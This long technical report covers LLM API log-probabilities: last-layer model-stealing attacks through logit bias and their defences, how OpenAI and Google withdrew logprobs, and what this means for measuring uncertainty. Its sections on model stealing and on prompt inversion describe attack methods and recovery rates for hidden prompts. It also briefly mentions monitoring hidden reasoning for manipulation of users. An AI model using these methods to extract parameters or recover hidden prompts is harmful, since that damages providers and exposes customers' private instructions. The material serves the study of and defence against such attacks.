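Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with a dimension of 4,096 have around that number. This estimate also assumes that GPT-3.5 Turbo resembled those models. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher if the model was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

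### What the attacks did not reach

The attacks recovered nothing below the last layer, which is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, W has about 262 million entries (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the model's parameters. The rank argument works only for a linear step, and the layers below contain nonlinear ones. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one. They were more concerned that an attack had extracted any exact parameters from a commercial model at all.

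*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement of the attack that narrows the unknown matrix G to a rotation or reflection, using the fact that the last normalisation step places all hidden vectors on a sphere. The paper also argues that the shape of the recovered hidden vectors can reveal a narrow nonlinear layer one level deeper, which cannot be detected from the rank alone. This would give information about the layer's size, but not a copy of its parameters.

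### Defences and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences, each with a cost to the company or its customers.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | Customers lose a way to steer the output |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops it | Customers can ban tokens but can't make them more or less likely |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers can't use both together |
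| Add noise to the logits | Stops it if there is enough noise | The model may become less useful |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Keeps attackers from collecting enough logits | The company must track requests across all customers, which is a privacy risk |
| Detect suspicious requests | Uncertain, because attackers often evade such systems | The company must develop a better detector than existing ones |
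| Add false dimensions to the last layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | The company must alter the model and add random noise |
| Put a nonlinear step inside the last layer | Stops it | The model becomes much less efficient |

Finlayson and colleagues considered removing logprobs as well. They concluded that this would not be enough in theory, because a customer who can set biases can learn about the logits from the generated text alone, with many more requests. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found another leak of this kind. Computers round the result when they add a bias to a logit, and in tests on public models this rounding revealed information that even a complete set of logprobs does not contain. They also describe how to suppress this particular leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

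Removing logit bias would end some legitimate uses. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a model to a new goal by adding the same set of biases at every step. This works perfectly only if the ideal adjustment for each token, relative to the others, is the same in every context, but customers can use it on closed models they can't retrain.

Adding noise would harm uncertainty measurement more than the other defences, because it would make every returned logprob less accurate. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) explores a more careful version, which changes the logits in ways meant to hide the rank but leave the model useful. A change too small to affect the text could still matter to a customer who needs exact logprobs.

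### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already restricted logprobs once when the attacks became public. Its older API had a setting called echo, which returned the customer's prompt along with the model's continuation. With logprobs switched on, it also returned the logprob of each token in the prompt. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two settings in 2023, though each still worked alone. The combination would have made their attack cheaper, because one request could have returned a list of logprobs for every position in a long prompt. Carlini and colleagues do not give OpenAI's reason for the change.

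The second restriction was a response to the attack. A blog post by the same researchers, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. They had the idea in 2020, realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

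The post describes both companies' solution as a limit on requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. OpenAI's customers could still send such requests, but a user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that the bias no longer changed the returned logprobs, though it still influenced which token the model produced. The web article *llm api probs* likewise reports that OpenAI now returns the logprobs from before the bias is applied. A token with a large bias can therefore appear in the answer but not in the returned list of logprobs.

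OpenAI's changelog does not mention this change, and some customers learned of it only when their programs stopped working. According to a reply in another thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, researchers had used the old behaviour to determine model parameters. The reply is unofficial, but it is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' statement that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack.

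OpenAI kept logit bias after the change. Its current help page lists the parameter for supported chat models, with values from -100 to 100.

### What customers lost

Before 2023, a customer could use echo to score an answer of any length. To compare "article" with "whitepaper" as labels for a document, the customer could send the question with each answer attached and add up the logprobs of the answer's tokens. This gave the answer's exact log-probability, even if the model would almost never produce it. Customers could no longer do this once echo and logprobs couldn't be combined.

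Logit bias offered a partial replacement when each option was a single token. Suppose a model gives the answers A to E probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.00001, and the remaining probability goes to openings such as "The" and "Option". If a user added the same large bias to all five letters, the old API would list exactly those letters. An equal bias does not change the ratios between their probabilities, so the list would show the relative probability of each option: 92.7% for A, 6.2% for B, 1.0% for C, 0.1% for D and 0.001% for E.

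On the chat service, this was possible for only 11 weeks, from the introduction of logprobs in December 2023 to the change in March 2024. Since then, the list has contained the model's most likely tokens before any bias is applied. The list grew from five tokens to 20 at about the same time, which partly made up for the change, but an unlikely option such as E can still be missing.

Customers also lost a way to extend the list. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* describes giving a negative bias to tokens whose probabilities are already known, so that the next most likely tokens take their places. With lists of five, 20 requests would have revealed the top 100 tokens.

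OpenAI's customers can now calculate only bounds on token entropy, but before the restrictions they could in principle have calculated it exactly. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that after collecting d full outputs from a model, a customer could calculate any further output from only d of its values, because the rest follow from the low-rank structure. They estimated that this would take 800 requests per output for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the prices they assumed, that would cost about 0.4 cents per generated token with a very short prompt. Few customers would have sent 80,000 requests to measure the uncertainty of a 100-token answer, but a researcher could have done so to check how much entropy the short lists leave out.

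### The case for leaving access open

Finlayson and colleagues saw the weakness as a feature that companies might want to keep. All of a model's outputs lie in the d-dimensional space that W defines, and this space differs for almost every model, so it can serve as a signature. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. An output from one copy fitted only that copy's space, not those of the copies saved just before and after it.

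A customer could use the signature to find out what a company had changed. If the logprobs for a fixed prompt changed but the space stayed the same, the company had probably added or edited a hidden prompt, or retrained only the lower layers. If the whole space changed, the company had probably retrained the full model. An auditor could also use the signature to catch a company that secretly sold access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A mismatch would not rule out copying, because slight retraining would change the signature.

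They thought these benefits outweighed the harm. Knowing the hidden dimension does not give a competitor the model's parameters or improve the competitor's own model. Full outputs can help someone imitate a model or recover its hidden prompt, but they considered both to be known attacks that their method only made cheaper.

The auditing argument is strongest where customers have no other evidence. A customer can still send the same prompts every week and watch for changes in the top 20 logprobs, allowing for small differences between repeated requests. This may show that something has changed, but without the full outputs the customer can't tell a new hidden prompt from a new model. The claim that cheaper access would do little harm looks weaker after later work on hidden prompts, some of it by Finlayson.

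### Recovering hidden prompts

Many companies build products by placing hidden instructions before each user's message, and these instructions affect the model's next-token probabilities. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced single words in Wikipedia passages with synonyms and measured the effect on the next-token distribution. The effect on the most likely tokens could nearly disappear later in the text, but much of the information about the change remained in the low-probability tokens, which a short top-k list omits.

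Morris and colleagues then trained a model with 222 million parameters to reconstruct prompts from the full next-token distributions of Llama 2 7B, an open model. They trained it on over 2 million instructions. It exactly recovered 27% of new prompts of the same type from the base model and 23% from the chat version. The best of 20 handwritten requests to reveal the prompt recovered 37% from the base model but none from the chat version.

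In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used the low-rank structure to improve on this. Because the full distribution depends on only d numbers, they could compress it from tens of thousands of values to a few thousand without losing information. This made it practical to use the distributions from up to 64 steps of an answer instead of only the first. Later steps help because models often repeat or paraphrase parts of their prompt.

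For Llama 2 Chat, exact recovery rose from 23% to 51% on prompts like those in the training data and from 17% to 60% on programming prompts from another dataset. Exact recovery was lower for the newer Llama 3 Instruct, at 33% and 22% on the same two tests.

Hidden instructions written by companies were harder still to recover. Nazir and colleagues measured how much the words of the recovered and real prompts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 2 Chat, the score was 0.89 on ordinary prompts but only 0.38 and 0.34 on two collections of hidden instructions. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.44. The method also transferred poorly between models. After training on one model, it scored 0.38 on another, Mistral 7B, while a method that used only generated text scored 0.61. An attacker would therefore probably need to collect training data from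 the target model, which is much easier with an open model than with a commercial one.

According to Nazir and colleagues, a company can easily block their method by removing logit bias, though this would make its API less useful. The method needs the logprobs of thousands of chosen tokens, which a list of the 20 most likely tokens does not provide. But hiding probabilities does not fully protect a prompt. The previous best result on the programming prompts, 17%, came from a method that needed only text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) presents a method that also works from text but assumes the attacker can download the model's weights. That assumption holds for companies such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights and also sells access to its models.

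Nazir and colleagues note that some APIs have dropped logit bias, but they do not attribute this to concerns about hidden prompts. The evidence suggests that OpenAI made its March 2024 change to protect model parameters rather than hidden prompts.

### Distillation as a possible motive

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can produce a similar model without copying any parameters. Log-probabilities make distillation more efficient because they show how likely each alternative token was, whereas generated text shows only the token the stronger model produced.

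Concern about distillation has grown since 2024. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models ("US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...", The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation can work with text alone, so withholding logprobs makes it less efficient but does not prevent it.

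Finlayson and colleagues suggest that companies may limit their outputs partly to prevent distillation, but they present this as a guess and cite no company statement. This motive does not explain OpenAI's March 2024 change well, because OpenAI lengthened its lists from five tokens to 20 at about the same time, giving anyone who wanted to distil its models more information per request. In October 2024 it also introduced a service that lets customers use the outputs of its large models to train its smaller ones, though this keeps the resulting models on OpenAI's own platform. Preventing distillation is a more plausible motive for the later decision to return no logprobs at all for newer models.

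## How OpenAI and Google withdrew log-probabilities from their newest models

OpenAI and Google withdrew log-probabilities (logprobs) model by model, mostly without announcing it. OpenAI's changelog explicitly mentions the withdrawal for only one model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The clearest statement about Google's Gemini 3 models is a reply on a developer forum. For most other models, the evidence comes from customers who reported the results of their API requests.

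### OpenAI's reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. According to a reply in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no reasoning model from o1-preview to GPT-5 returned logprobs. The customer who started the thread had used logprobs to estimate the reliability of answers that a program drew from retrieved documents, but had to stop requesting them after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

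Users in a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote the error message for GPT-5: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The message comes with code 400, meaning an invalid request, and does not include OpenAI's reason for the restriction.

The message doesn't describe the restriction accurately either. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports the same refusal for GPT-5.3 Chat, the "Instant" model in ChatGPT. The reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* adds that GPT-5 Chat, which answers without reasoning, did not return logprobs.

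Reasoning does not prevent a model from returning logprobs. A reasoning model computes a probability for every token of its answer, as any other language model does, and Google returned logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering. The user who replied in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guesses that OpenAI dropped logprobs because it already had to run a separate calculation to hide special tokens and mask tokens outside the top 20. The placeholder -9999.0 shows that the masking exists, but the user offers no evidence that it led to the withdrawal.

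### Partial access from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025 with a new default reasoning setting, "none", which makes the model answer without hidden reasoning. Customers then found that they could get logprobs again. OpenAI did not mention this in its announcement of the model.

*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* contains the most detailed tests. The users who ran them sent their requests to the Responses API, which OpenAI launched in March 2025 and now recommends for new projects. Its "include" setting requests the logprobs of the tokens in the answer, and "top_logprobs" sets how many alternatives to list. Some time after the release of GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, one user tried combinations of the two settings on four models.

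| Request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Include" only | Worked | Worked |
| "Top_logprobs" only | No error, but no logprobs | No error, but no logprobs |
| Both, with a list of one token | Worked | Worked |
| Both, with a list of two or more | Worked up to five | Server error |
| "Include" with a temperature of 0 | Worked | Worked |

The server errors look more like a bug than a policy. They have code 500, which indicates a fault on OpenAI's side, whereas OpenAI normally refuses requests for logprobs with code 400 or 403 and a message explaining why. A later post in the thread also reported that a request for 20 alternatives had started to work on GPT-5.4, though it still failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

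The user who started the thread also reported that GPT-5.2 had returned logprobs until a few days earlier, when requests for them began to fail, even without asking for alternative tokens. The user who ran the tests could not reproduce the failure. Researchers who use these models have reason to save the full responses, because the same request may not work a week later.

The logprobs of the generated tokens alone may be almost enough for detecting wrong answers, as Villani and colleagues' results for perplexity suggest, but they are not enough for choosing between fixed options. Suppose a model has to label a review as positive, negative or neutral, and it produces "Neutral" with a probability of 0.55. If the three labels hold all the probability, the other two share 0.45. "Positive" might have 0.44, which would make the decision close, or both might have 0.225, which would give "Neutral"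 a clear lead. A customer can't tell these cases apart without the logprobs of the alternatives.

The users in the thread who stated their reasoning setting were using "none". The logprobs they received are therefore for answers the model gave without reasoning, which may be less accurate than its answers after reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra and the models without documentation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and listed changes for customers to consider before switching to it. The model does not return logprobs and has no "none" setting for reasoning. It also does not accept custom values for temperature or top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. OpenAI gave no reason for these changes.

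Customers had obtained logprobs from earlier reasoning models by using the "none" setting, which OpenAI removed from its newest models. But its removal doesn't explain the restriction, because OpenAI could return logprobs for the answer and still hide the reasoning.

For the other recent models, OpenAI's changelog gives release dates but does not mention logprobs:

- GPT-5.5 (24 April 2026)
- GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9 July)
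- GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September)
- GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) and GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October)
- GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November)

The lack of an entry is weak evidence either way, since the changelog also has no entry for the return of logprobs with GPT-5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra probably has the same restriction as its direct predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 reasons at a medium level by default, so a customer who wants logprobs from it should first try setting reasoning to "none", if the model accepts that setting.

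The quickest way to find out whether a model returns log-probabilities is to send a test request. It should use both logprob settings and ask for at least two alternatives, because a request for one would have missed the fault in GPT-5.2. A 400 or 403 error with a message about logprobs is a refusal, while a 500 error may be temporary. If the request succeeds, the customer should also check that the list of alternatives isn't empty, because users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* sometimes received an empty list along with the generated token's logprob.

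For questions with fixed answers, OpenAI has offered a separate service since October 2026, the Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna.

### When the older OpenAI models shut down

According to OpenAI's reference page for its chat service, support for settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. The page gives shutdown dates but doesn't list which models return logprobs.

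| Model | Announced shutdown | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 11 December 2026 | Refused |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | Yes, in users' tests |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | None announced | Partly, in users' tests |

After 14 January 2027, a customer who needs logprobs from an OpenAI chat model will have to use GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, unless one of the undocumented models also returns them. GPT-5.1 will be available for only 11 weeks after that date.

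The shutdowns will also make it impossible to repeat published results on these models, including those of Kang and colleagues and Villani and colleagues. From mid-January, other researchers will only be able to reanalyse saved responses.

### Google's launch and the first interruptions

Google sells access to its Gemini models through two services, the Gemini API and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which is now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Customers often found that logprobs worked on one service but not the other.

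At first, access to logprobs through Gemini was very limited. In the thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a customer wanted to know how confident a model was in particular fields of a long structured answer. The examples the customer found returned only an average over the whole answer, which can't show that one field is doubtful. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a setting for token logprobs, but after three requests the customer received an error about a daily limit. Other users received a message that the model did not support logprobs.

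Google officially launched the feature on Vertex AI on 16 July 2025, with one to 20 alternatives per token. Dong, of Google's developer relations team, proposed several uses in the announcement. A program could send an answer to a human if the two most likely labels had similar logprobs, or accept a label only if its probability was above 90%. It could also use the average logprob to estimate how well retrieved documents supported an answer. In a demonstration with invented documents, the average was highest when the search had found the right text, but this was not a test of accuracy.

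On or around 24 October 2025, the Gemini API began rejecting requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several users reported this in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, and one of them looked for an announcement but found none. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned logprobs, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vertex AI. One user who had relied on logprobs for almost a year said that the service offering them and the way to request them had changed repeatedly.

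### The withdrawal from Gemini 3

Vertex AI stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. A user reported the change in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, which dates from between 19 February, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the end of April. The user wrote that the same request had worked until that day but now produced an error message that the model did not support logprobs.

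Another user suggested that the models might be moving from preview to full release. This seems unlikely for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google Cloud still listed as a preview in November. The same user then reported that logprobs had stopped working for Gemini 2.5 too. That failure was either temporary or limited to some customers, because another customer later got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, this customer, J_Kvt, reported testing the newer models on both of Google's services and receiving no logprobs from either. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether the feature would return. J_Kvt must have asked this after 21 July 2026, when Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, and probably before 13 August, when Gemini 3.7 Flash came out. The reply was that the models were working as intended and "logprobs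 are no longer returned for 3.X models". It included no reason and did not address whether the feature would return.

A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but Google's documentation is consistent with this one. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* described settings for temperature, penalties and random seeds but none for log-probabilities. Documentation from Pydantic, which makes software for building AI applications, links to a log-probabilities section on that page, so Google Cloud has apparently removed the section.

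Google's newer Interactions API, launched in December 2025, has no setting for logprobs, even where the older interface has one. When LossFunctionary asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the reply was that Google had simplified the interface by removing "candidates", the alternative answers to a single request. The older interface placed the logprobs inside each candidate, so removing candidates removed the logprobs too. An interface that returns one answer could still return that answer's logprobs, and the reply doesn't explain why Google didn't put them elsewhere.

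### Gemini 4 and the end of Gemini 2.5

Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026, starting with Argon on 13 October (Google, 2026). Carbon followed on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). The announcements describe context lengths, reasoning levels, file formats and prices, but do not mention logprobs.

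Google Cloud's guide to switching from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 doesn't mention logprobs either, although it lists many settings that customers must remove. The omission would make sense if Gemini 3 had already stopped returning logprobs, because customers would have had nothing to remove. Gemini 4 therefore probably doesn't return them, but the forum reply covered only "3.X models", and a test request would give a firmer answer.

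Gemini 2.5 was the last generation with widely reported support for logprobs, and Google is now withdrawing the Gemini 2.5 models from the Gemini API. On 18 September 2026, Google limited access to customers who had used the models before, but wrote that it was not deprecating them (marking them for withdrawal). Google then deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements.

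Since 1 December, the Gemini API has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Confidence levels differ between the old and new models, so any threshold that a customer tuned on an old model may no longer be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available.

The rerouting may not affect Google Cloud customers, because Google Cloud retires models on its own timetable. For example, the Gemini API replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash with a newer model in October 2026, but Google Cloud plans to keep 3.5 Flash until at least 19 May 2027. The most recent report of working logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google Cloud is J_Kvt's, from the summer of 2026.

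### The loss of temperature control

Both companies have also stopped letting customers control how some of their newest models sample tokens. Google's policy is better documented. On 21 July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens). According to Google's guide to the models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings, and future generations will return an error if a request contains them.

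A customer who sets the temperature to 0 on Gemini 3.6 Flash gets no warning that the setting has no effect. A program that relies on always receiving the most likely answer would then treat random variation as a change in the model or the data. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describes the same behaviour for these settings, but states that custom penalties for repeated tokens cause an error.

Users had complained earlier, in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, that they could no longer adjust temperature and top-p for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though one reported that the API still allowed it. In *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google tells customers to remove the three settings, and it gives the same instruction for Gemini 4 in Google Cloud's guide.

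Google Cloud's explanation for this change is that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". This could mean that Google has chosen one temperature that works well, or that the software varies the temperature during an answer. In either case, customers don't know how the distribution they sample from relates to the one the model produces at T = 1, which is a problem for methods that estimate uncertainty from repeated answers.

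Google recommends that customers who want more consistent answers write explicit rules in the system instruction, the text that describes how a model should behave. These rules may make one answer much more likely than the others, but they can't make the software always choose the most likely token. Adding them also changes the prompt, so the customer would be measuring uncertainty about a slightly different question.

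Google has removed two other features that are useful for measuring uncertainty. Gemini 3 and later models can't return several answers to one request, so a customer who wants ten samples has to send ten requests. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, customers also can't write the beginning of the model's answer. Some did this to skip introductory phrases, so that the model's first token would be the answer itself. Google suggests using a system instruction or a required output format instead.

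OpenAI's support for sampling settings is less clear for models other than GPT-6 Astra. Its chat service has a temperature setting from 0 to 2, but support depends on the model. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that earlier GPT-5 models returned an error for any top-p other than 0.98, while GPT-5.1 and later versions accepted custom values for top-p and temperature. The user could not tell whether these models applied the values or silently ignored them.

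A customer can check whether a model applies the temperature setting by sending it an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a random English word, 50 times at a temperature of 0 and 50 times at 1. If the answers vary just as much at 0 as at 1, the setting probably has no effect. If they are nearly identical at 0 but vary at 1, the setting is being applied. The prompt needs to have many likely answers, because one with an obvious answer would give the same result at both temperatures.

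### Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic had never offered logprobs as of 2025. Neither its original text-completion service nor the Messages API that replaced it had a setting for them, so users of its Claude models received only the generated text.

In 2025, the Messages API accepted a temperature between 0 and 1, as well as top-p and top-k. Customers who turned on extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, could not change the temperature or top-k. The rules may differ for later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

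### Access on 5 December 2026

In this table, "documented" means the policy appears in the company's own documentation, and "users" means the evidence comes from customers' reports or tests.

| Provider and model | Logprobs | Custom temperature | Shutdown or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Up to 20 alternatives (documented setting, confirmed by use) | 0 to 2 (documented) | 14 January 2027 |
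| OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Refused (users) | Not supported (users) | 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 | Up to five alternatives (users) | Accepted, but possibly ignored (users) | 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2 | Yes, but a server error for two or more alternatives (users) | Accepted, but possibly ignored (users) | None announced |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 | Same error at first, later up to 20 alternatives (users) | Accepted, but possibly ignored (users) | None announced |
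| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Not supported (documented, no reason given) | Not supported (documented, no reason given) | None announced |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 | Not mentioned in the changelog | Not mentioned in the changelog | None announced |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Only on Vertex AI since October 2025 (users) | Accepted (documented) | Replaced in the Gemini API on 1 December 2026 |
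| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | None since early 2026 (users and forum reply, no reason given) | Not recommended (documented) | No date given |
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash | None (forum reply, no reason given) | Ignored (documented) | On Google Cloud, 28 January 2027 for 3.6 Flash and 21 July 2027 or later for 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Google: Gemini 4 models | Not mentioned in the release notes or migration guide | Customers must remove the setting (documented) | Gemini API replaces Argon with Carbon on 15 December 2026 |
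| Anthropic: Claude models | Never offered, as of 2025 | 0 to 1 without extended thinking, as of 2025 | Not applicable |

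## Hidden reasoning text and the probability of the final answer

The probability a reasoning model assigns to its final answer depends on the reasoning text it produced beforehand. Most closed reasoning models return no log-probabilities (logprobs), but Google Cloud did return them for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An answer's logprobs measure only how strongly one reasoning text points to that answer, but a customer can easily mistake them for the model's overall confidence in it. Another run on the same question might reach a different answer with an equally high probability.

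### What closed providers return in place of the text

OpenAI tells customers exactly how many reasoning tokens the model used for each answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, this number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Customers pay for these tokens as output even though they can't read them.

If OpenAI doesn't store the conversation, the response also contains an encrypted block of the reasoning tokens. The customer can send this block back with the next request so the model can build on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI discards the block if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also discards it if the customer has edited the part of the conversation that precedes it.

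Customers can also request a summary of the reasoning, though OpenAI may first require them to verify their organisation. Summaries are sometimes missing, which a reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes as known behaviour for o3 and o3-pro, particularly when the model has access to tools.

In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models returned summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text.

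### OpenAI's reasons for hiding it

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gives user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons for hiding o1's reasoning text. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It argued that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning text to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users text without that training. OpenAI acknowledged disadvantages to hiding the text, and tried to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer.

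The guide to reasoning models gives another reason, which is to prevent distillation. It describes the removal of encrypted blocks, for example when a customer switches to another model family, as one of OpenAI's "safeguards against distillation". This confirms the motive that Finlayson and colleagues guessed, but for reasoning text rather than logprobs.

The answer's logprobs could in principle reveal something about the hidden reasoning text, as they can about a hidden prompt, but logprobs for only 20 tokens at each position would reveal much less than the full distribution.

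### Conditional and marginal answer probability

Let x be the question, r a reasoning text and a an answer. The conditional answer probability, p(a | x, r), is the probability of the answer after one particular reasoning text. The marginal answer probability averages over all the texts the model might have produced, weighting each by its own probability:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

The logprob of an answer token gives p(a | x, r) for a single r. For example, suppose that a model's reasoning leads to X in 60% of runs, after which it produces X with probability 0.99. In the other 40%, the reasoning leads to Y, and the model produces Y with probability 0.98. If the model has no third answer, the marginal probability of X is

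0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.602

A customer who called the API once would probably receive X with a reported probability of 99%. The customer could instead receive Y with a reported probability of 98%, although Y's marginal probability is only 39.8%. If X is correct, the model answers correctly in about 60% of runs, but the API returns a probability of 98% or 99% in nearly all of them.

Entropy shows how much of the uncertainty goes missing. With A for the answer and R for the reasoning text,

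H(A | x) = H(A | x, R) + I(A; R | x)

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the answer once the reasoning is complete. The second, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that the reasoning text resolves. In the example, they are 0.07 and 0.60 nats. Answer logprobs reflect only the first term, which is 11% of the total.

Publishing the reasoning text would not solve this problem, because the sum runs over every text the model might have produced. Like predictive entropy, the sum has too many terms to compute, so researchers can only estimate it from samples. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) estimates it by averaging over independently sampled reasoning texts, and points out that many texts together can give an answer a high probability even if each text is individually unlikely. A customer of a closed model can estimate the sum by calling the API repeatedly.

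Turning reasoning off does not give the marginal probability either. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the marginal probability from the probability of an answer without reasoning. A model might rarely get a long multiplication right immediately but nearly always get it right by working through the steps. The option is also disappearing. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.5 accepts the "none" setting for reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models reject it.

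The probability of a final answer moves gradually from the marginal to the conditional as the model reasons. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) define the probability of each final answer given the first k reasoning tokens, averaged over all the ways the text might continue. At k = 0 this is the marginal probability, and at the end of the text it is the conditional one. They estimated it for 16 open models by cutting reasoning texts off at several points and sampling new continuations. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but the probability then shifted to 18. The logprob of the final "18" would not show that 12 had once been more likely. Users of closed models can't repeat this experiment because the reasoning text is hidden, so they can't restart the model partway through it.

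### Answer probabilities after reasoning in open models

If the reasoning usually settles the answer, the answer's probability should be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. Researchers can check this on open models. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) compared direct answers with answers after reasoning and found that reasoning made models more confident in the option they chose. The increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Reasoning also worsened standard measures of calibration for most of the models.

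In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested whether the answer's probability could still separate right answers from wrong ones in open models that take both images and text. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if a score ranks the answers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table gives this ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, for the same model prompted to reason first, and for a version trained to reason. The last column gives the ratio for a different score, the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

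| Test | Answer probability, direct | Answer probability, prompted to reason | Answer probability, trained to reason | Agreement, trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.223 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.502 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.455 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.767 |

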